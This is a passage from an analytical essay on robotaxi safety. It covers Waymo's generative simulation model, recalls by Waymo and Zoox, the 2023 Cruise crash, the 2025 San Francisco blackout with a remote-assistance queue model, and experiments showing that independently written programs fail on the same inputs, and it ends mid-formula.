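The fleet's own driving is the cheapest source of rare scenes. Engineers search the logs for near misses, odd objects and moments when a car drove badly, then add them to the training data or the tests. A large fleet encounters events that one driver would almost never see. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At that rate, an event that happens once per ten million miles would occur about once every five weeks. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 1,000 years. The drawback is that the event must first happen to somebody on a public road.

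Engineers can also stage a scene on a closed site with borrowed vehicles, props and actors. The engineers know exactly what is in the scene and what the car should do, but each scene takes hours to stage and covers few variations.

Another method alters a recorded drive in a simulator, such as by sending the car along a different route. Some simulators reconstruct the scene only from the recorded images. Their images degrade when the new route is too far from the original, because the cameras never recorded those views. A generative model can fill in the missing views or produce an entirely new scene.

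### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative model of this kind, the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates realistic, interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own road data, so they are little help with situations its cars have never faced. Genie 3's broader training allows the Waymo World Model to simulate encounters with an elephant, a tornado, or snow on a palm-lined street.

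Waymo's cars have cameras and also measure distance with LiDAR, so Waymo further trained the model to produce LiDAR output along with the camera images. The driving software can then process a simulated scene much as it would a real one.

Engineers steer the model in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** They choose what the Waymo car does. They can replay a drive in which the car yielded, for example, and find out whether it could safely have gone ahead.
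- **Scene layout:** They place other road users, change the road or set the traffic lights.
- **Language:** They write prompts that change the weather or time of day, or that describe an entirely new scene.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in that scene. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage. A more efficient version of the model simulates longer scenes, such as navigating a narrow lane.

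Waymo writes that its software drives billions of simulated miles and that the World Model prepares it for rare situations, but the company did not publish any measurement of how much the generated scenes improve its driving. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also didn't specify how much it uses the scenes for training versus testing. A test scene can reveal a failure, but the model's failure rate (mₖ in the earlier formula) stays the same until engineers fix something.

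A convincing test would resemble the hurricane experiment. Engineers would train one version of the software with generated floods and another without, then compare the two on real or staged floods. Testing only on generated floods could mislead them, because the software might learn quirks of the generator, as Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier memorised a noise pattern. Such quirks seem most likely in the LiDAR output, since Genie 3 learned from video. If simulated water reflects laser pulses differently from real water, the software could do well in the simulator and badly on the road.

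### School buses

US law requires a company to file a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if it has already repaired every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo filed one in May 2025, months after it had finished updating the cars. The cars' software had sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024.

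The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a situation that was neither rare nor unforeseen. School buses are common, and every US state requires drivers to stop for one that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traces the failure to an interaction between two parts of its software. One part keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The other predicts what road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated August 20, 2025. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated the car as blocking the bus.

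Waymo's cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July, before this release. Koopman had objected that each software update could invalidate the miles driven before it, and this one introduced a failure that could not have appeared during those miles.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued too early. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Using its own logs, Waymo began updating cars about six weeks after the first event, which is fast. But the August release may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools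 had counted six since May.

The violations continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 by December 5, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and of 24 by mid-January. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the earlier cases, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

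In early December, the district helped Waymo stage the scene. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* says the district offered its parking lots for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin it was a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The district's transportation director counted two or three more violations afterwards, but that is weak evidence against staging because Waymo may not yet have used the recordings. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that had led the software to make wrong predictions.

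One later violation had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote assistant. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after the assistant wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

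In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025. But the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it, so this majority does not show whether incidents became less frequent. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. Austin alone had recorded nearly five violations a month up to mid-January. If even one a month had continued, the chance of none in about five months of school would be under 1%. The improvement is probably real, unless Waymo reduced its driving near buses or the police wrote fewer tickets.

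### Flooded roads

Waymo's examples in February 2026 included a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under standing floodwater, with furniture floating. On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

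Neither the announcement nor the filing reveals whether generated floods were part of the training for the software in that car, so the accident is not a test of the World Model. It does show that detecting a hazard is only half the task. If a is the chance that the software misses a flood, and b is the chance that it responds wrongly to one it has detected, then

m = a + (1 − a) × b

Suppose the software misses 1% of floods and drives into 20% of those it detects, for a total failure rate of 20.8%. Halving the missed floods lowers this only to 20.4%, while halving the wrong responses lowers it to 10.9%. Generated scenes can help with both detection and response, but someone still has to specify the right response. That is hard because the depth of water is difficult to judge from its surface, and a car that stopped at every wet lane would block traffic whenever it rained.

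Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This lowers fₖ, the frequency of the event, but does not change how the software responds. On May 11, NHTSA was still asking for a description of the final remedy. The restrictions apparently did not keep every car out of floodwater. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

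### Smoke at a fire

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under remote guidance, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis.

Zoox had foreseen smoke to some extent, since it described the planned update as an improvement to its existing smoke detection. The scene combined smoke with an emergency that lacked the cones that usually mark a closed road. In the meantime, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires.

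The company reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. That is weak evidence of how often the software would fail in smoke, because the fleet had only 105 cars, which had probably met very few such scenes. The incident was also part of a wider problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that a week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US car-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

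Earlier Zoox recalls involved more ordinary surroundings. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, from 2025, describes a defect in which a car moving at less than 0.5 m/s might not detect a person lying right beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 vehicles that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. The first defect suits simulation or a staged test with a dummy, since a company cannot reasonably wait for real examples to accumulate.

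### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director said before the launch that freeway collisions are more severe, and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its first repairs, which improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other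 hazards, or both. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car sped up despite warning signs and lights.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. It resumed freeway trips from June 25.

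The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol officers who were creating a traffic break. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Drivers have no sign or painted line to follow, but most stay behind the patrol car.

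On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It noted that the new incidents had followed corrective actions for similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states. It filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on November 19 and is still working on the remedy. The California ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work.

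The filings list 13 incidents for April and May and 11 for October 1 to November 9. Without the freeway mileage in each period, we can't tell whether the June update made entries less frequent. The update did not work at every closure the cars encountered. Waymo attributes the later incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That could mean the old failure persisted or the cars encountered new variants of it, which would be closer to Koopman's heavy tail.

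The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three each on November 5 and 9. All the cars run much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, as the towed pickup in Phoenix did. Clusters make the problem easier to find in the logs, but workers behind the cones may face several cars in one night.

### An officer hidden from view

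Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, also covering 4,488 vehicles. It followed a crash on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer who was directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report from Austin, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces with the exact day removed, probably concerns the same collision. In that report, the Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, an officer had directed the other driver into the intersection, and nobody reported an injury.

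The software had interpreted the hand signal correctly but apparently lacked a rule that the instruction still applied once the officer was out of sight. Teaching this requires sequences in which the officer disappears and the correct action stays the same, so still images of officers would not be enough. A simulator that lets engineers place a truck between the car and the officer could produce many such sequences.

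Waymo released the update gradually from mid-September and finished on November 6. No repeat is known, but a month with the whole fleet updated is too short to show that the repair works.

### A low crash rate and poor handling of odd scenes

Despite these failures, the evidence so far suggests that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. By September 2026, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on the human data coming from comparable roads, but NPR notes that separate analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that the cars are safer. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving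 on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

Robotaxis can have a low average crash rate and still handle unusual scenes poorly, because such scenes make up so little of their driving. The invented figures below show serious crashes per 100 million miles.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
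|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| Unusual scenes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | 1.8 |

The robotaxis have 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but they are five times as dangerous in unusual scenes. More than half of their remaining crashes happen in those scenes, so further progress in ordinary driving would help less and less.

Most of the incidents behind the recalls don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or from the autumn's closed-lane incidents, which is partly luck. Even if the 11 closed-lane incidents had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident, and the evidence is weaker because the incidents were clustered.

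People often make some of these errors too. Cameras on Austin's school buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's share is tiny. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, which the counts don't include.

An average also applies only to the mix of roads where the company collected it. If a move onto freeways made unusual scenes five times as common in the example above, robotaxis would have 5.8 serious crashes per 100 million miles and human drivers would have 20.8. The robotaxis' advantage would shrink from 91% to 72%, even though the software had not gotten worse.

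## Robotaxi fallbacks in the 2023 Cruise crash and the 2025 San Francisco blackout

When a driverless car encounters a scene that its software can't handle, it can stop where it is, pull over, or request guidance from remote staff. Stopping needs little more than working brakes, but it may leave the car in a traffic lane. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving with the same sensors and software that may be failing.

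Remote assistance adds human judgement. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's remote operators advise a car on the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds. This requires a data connection and a free operator, and the car has to wait somewhere until the advice arrives.

Engineers call the stable, stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard for what qualifies. Smith thinks a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over. Robotaxi companies classify their cars as Level 4, where the car must reach safety by itself.

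An earlier death shows what can happen when engineers suppress a fallback. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving and, to avoid false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before the software could brake hard. The last remaining layer was a human safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

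### The Cruise crash

In January 2024, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, published an investigation of its 2023 crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering firm Exponent contributed a technical analysis.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan entered a San Francisco intersection side by side on a green light. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit the pedestrian, who landed in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over the pedestrian at about 19 mph and stopped.

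The pedestrian was now low to the ground, partly under the car, and the software had lost track of them. It wrongly classified the collision as the kind of side impact after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped before finishing the manoeuvre because it detected abnormal behaviour at a rear wheel, apparently caused by the trapped pedestrian.

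A camera on the car's left side captured the pedestrian's legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, when staying in the lane risks a second collision. In the Cruise crash, the software chose to pull over based on the same mistaken picture of the scene that had caused it to lose track of the pedestrian. Suppose that software loses track of a person in 2% of collisions with pedestrians, and that a check for people in the way before pulling over also fails 2% of the time. Both failures would happen in one such collision in 2,500 if they were independent, but in one in 50 if the check relied on the same tracking.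 A proven backup controller would have had the same weakness unless it independently measured what was under the car.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman criticises the pull-over as an overly aggressive response that made a bad situation worse. Remote staff had little time to intervene, because driving 20 feet takes only a few seconds. A simpler rule would have kept the car stopped after any contact with a person until someone had checked. The software would not have had to locate the pedestrian, but it would still have had to recognise that the collision involved a person.

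Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in 2025, that would be between once every five weeks and about once a year.

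California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* traces Cruise's closure to the crash. Cruise's fix made its cars more likely to stay where they were, which was right for this crash, but Waymo's cars did harm in the same city two years later by staying put.

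### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer.

The following timeline combines Smart Cities Dive (2025) with filings to the California Public Utilities Commission from Waymo (2026) and the city (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

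| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E begins to lose power on a large scale. The outage peaks about two hours later, at some 130,000 customers. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it to make room for other units. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power. 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline for first responders. |
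| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

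*Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days later, reported that Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The outage had also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the backlog added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

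Waymo at first claimed that its data on stopped cars were confidential, but it disclosed some of the data in the January filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total is for stops, about two per car, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

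Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic jams and for yielding to other vehicles, so dark signals did not cause all of that time. But many stops may have lasted far longer than two minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a March 2026 city hearing to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders had moved two, but SFMTA found at least four cases of first responders moving a car. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle, and one of those transit vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

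The city considers these numbers too low, because the emergency left its staff little time to write reports. It also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the outage's. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and most had nothing to do with Waymo. The delays to the ambulance and the two fire responses are stronger evidence of harm, because dispatch records connect each one to a particular car.

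The hotline was a separate weak point. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. But dispatchers made only about six calls an hour, which two dedicated staff could easily have handled. Reserving a few staff for the fire department and 911 would have cost much less than staffing for the surge.

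### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble.

The delay looks shorter in Waymo's account than in the city's records. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals for several hours, requests surged at about 5 p.m., and it suspended service 55 minutes later. The city's records show a car in the way of firefighters at 2:20 and dispatchers calling from about 3, when Waymo also knew that its own buildings had no power. This is good evidence for Koopman's criticism, although one blocked street would not by itself justify stopping a whole fleet.

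Waymo does not explain why requests surged about two hours after the outage peaked. Sunset was just before 5 p.m., so darkness on unlit streets may have made the cars less certain, though that is only a guess.

Suspending rides also does not remove cars from the street. During the blackout, the cars still had to drive to a parking space or a depot, often through more dark intersections, which helps explain why reports peaked after the suspension.

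Waymo called the outage a "unique challenge". Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios, "This is not an edge case." Koopman and Cummings have the better argument, because power cuts are common in California and Waymo had already programmed its cars for dark signals. There had also been a warning about the hotline. SFMTA describes an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

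### How a queue of cars builds up

An invented example shows how a well-staffed system can fail this quickly. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, so all 40 can handle 4,800.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour. The 800 requests take 24,000 seconds of work, which keeps about seven assistants busy. If the cars send their requests independently, the number of busy assistants follows a Poisson distribution, and more than 15 would be busy less than 0.2% of the time. A manager who saw months of such data might reasonably conclude that 40 assistants were far too many.

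In a blackout, each car might instead need an answer every three minutes of driving, or 20 times an hour. The fleet would then generate 16,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the assistants can handle.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. The 40 assistants release 80 cars a minute. Each car drives for three minutes on average before it needs help again, so only 80 × 3 = 240 cars are moving at any moment. Another 40 are getting an answer, and the remaining 520 are waiting. The average wait is 6.5 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

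The change is also fast. If the request rate jumps suddenly, about 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes, which is nearly the jam's full size. An operator who takes an hour to react faces a jam that has been near that size for 50 minutes.

Independent requests rarely coincide, so a small staff with some spare capacity can serve many cars. A blackout removes that advantage because every car needs help with the same problem on the same evening. A company can learn almost nothing about this risk from ordinary data. Doubling the staff to 80 would make no visible difference on a normal day, and during the blackout it would still leave about 240 cars in the queue.

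Waymo's real request rate and answering time may be quite different from those in the example. KQED reports that the company has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 20 in the example. Even if all 70 had handled only San Francisco requests, at 30 seconds each they could have answered 8,400 an hour, about half of the example's 16,000. Waymo's director of product management told the city that the company can add assistants when demand rises, but on December 20 it did not do so fast enough.

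The model also leaves out where the cars are on the street. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff may have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car independently might handle their requests in the wrong order. Smith also suspects that the industry has poor methods for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

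### When the connection fails too

More assistants would not help if the cars could not reach them. LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who blamed some of the delayed confirmations on the outage's "impact on local connectivity". In its later account to the state, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. Both could have contributed to the delays, and the published figures do not show how much each did.

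In an earlier, smaller case in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise blamed the stall on a music festival across town that had overloaded the mobile network.

In 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. A stoppage of that size almost certainly had a common cause. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down once in 1,000 hours and blocks the road for half an hour. If the breakdowns were independent, there would be about one an hour, and 100 cars would practically never be stopped at once. A shared software fault or a lost link to a central system could stop that many cars together. More remote assistants might not solve either problem, since they may depend on the same software and link.

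Stopping is usually safe for one car because other traffic can go around it. When hundreds of cars stop, they can block streets that everyone else needs, including ambulances. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when people might be trying to leave the city on the same streets.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo made three changes that directly affect the queue. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company has also revised its staffing and procedures for large incidents, though its representatives could not say at the hearing how many people it had added.

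In the example, suppose marking the region lets cars cross nine out of ten dark signals without sending a request. Each car then sends two requests an hour, and about 13 assistants can handle the whole fleet. Achieving the same result by hiring would take well over 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

But the update removes a human check from most of those crossings. If the software would make a dangerous choice at one dark signal in 2,000, and assistants would have caught every such error, removing the check entirely would add three or four dangerous choices over 7,000 crossings. Whether that is better than hundreds of blocked lanes depends on the true error rate, which Waymo has not published. Assistants also make mistakes, such as wrongly clearing a car to pass a school bus in Austin. The benefit also depends on Waymo's staff marking the right area quickly,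 within minutes if the surge is as sudden as in the example.

In the Insurance Journal article, Cummings and Koopman call for additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, which would make operators show they can cope with large-scale failures. Cummings also wants backup remote staff. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A state law, AB 1777, sets a narrower standard. From July 1, 2026, first responders must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

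### Later tests

Three days after that deadline, crowds gathered in San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Neither the update for dark signals nor faster answers from remote staff could have helped, because a car without charge needs a charger or a tow truck.

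Afterwards Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". The date and place of the fireworks were public knowledge, so Waymo could have limited the number of cars nearby. The city now uses geofences, or digital boundaries, to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

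A storm on November 18, 2026 was a better test of whether Waymo had learned to act early. According to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m., but by then one car was blocking a flooded intersection and water or some other fault had disabled another. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes several such incidents.

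Under the queue model, reducing the fleet in advance is the right response. With 200 cars instead of 800, even 20 requests per car per hour total only 4,000 an hour, which 40 assistants can handle. It is unclear how much the smaller fleet helped, because no count of stops is available to compare with the 1,593 of the previous December. The storm also did not test the new treatment of dark signals. The most useful figure for judging that treatment would be the number of requests per dark signal in another large outage.

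ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later, Waymo went further and paused rides in the Bay Area before the next storms arrived. Pausing early works for hazards that can be forecast, but not for an earthquake or a substation fire. It also leaves people without robotaxis in bad weather. That is tolerable while they have other ways to travel, but Smith has called for emergency planning that allows for a time when many people depend on driverless cars, and some of them might need one to evacuate.

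## Whether separate safety layers fail separately

In both the Cruise crash and the San Francisco blackout, a single problem undermined the cars' normal driving and their fallback. Engineers add a second layer hoping it will work when the first fails. If each of two layers misses one hazard in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. In the 1980s, computer scientists tested this kind of independence assumption on ordinary programs, which they could run a million times.

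### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. This protects against programming errors only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a large test of that condition.

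Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

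They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The expected numbers in the table assume independence and are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

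| Programs failing on the same input | Observed in a million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 1,255 | about 127 |
| Three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |

Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. A shared background does not seem to explain this, since the faults that programs had in common always appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

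One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle the points form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every test that the second did. If those failures had been independent, the two programs would have been unlikely to fail the same test even once in a million tests.

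### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In a UCLA study with six programs, the programmers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

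In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that a voting system compares only the programs' outputs. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, so counting identical faults cannot establish that programs fail independently. The UCLA team had not tested for independence. Their specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

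The best evidence in the reply is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The study team included one of the critics, John Kelly, and used a development method that closely resembled UCLA's. After 921,000 tests, the team also found that the programs did not fail independently. This largely resolves the complaint about method, although all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

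The UCLA study offers slight evidence that testing may leave shared mistakes behind. Its team found 11 more faults after acceptance, and two of those were identical. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that some errors are hard to catch for the same reason that many people make them. Someone who forgets a case when writing a program may also forget it when writing the tests.

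Neither side had shown that extra versions are useless. In the original experiment, the average three-version system failed on about four inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for the average single program. The improvement was roughly 18-fold, but it would have been expected to exceed 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

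### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x, which measures how difficult x is. If two programs are developed so separately that, for any given x, one program's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails, then both fail on x with probability θ(x)².

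In use, inputs arrive at random, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Inputs almost always vary in difficulty, so even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

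The same reasoning applies to a model and its monitor, or to any other pair of layers. Let θ_A and θ_B be their chances of failing in a given situation, and a and b the averages of those chances. By definition, their covariance is

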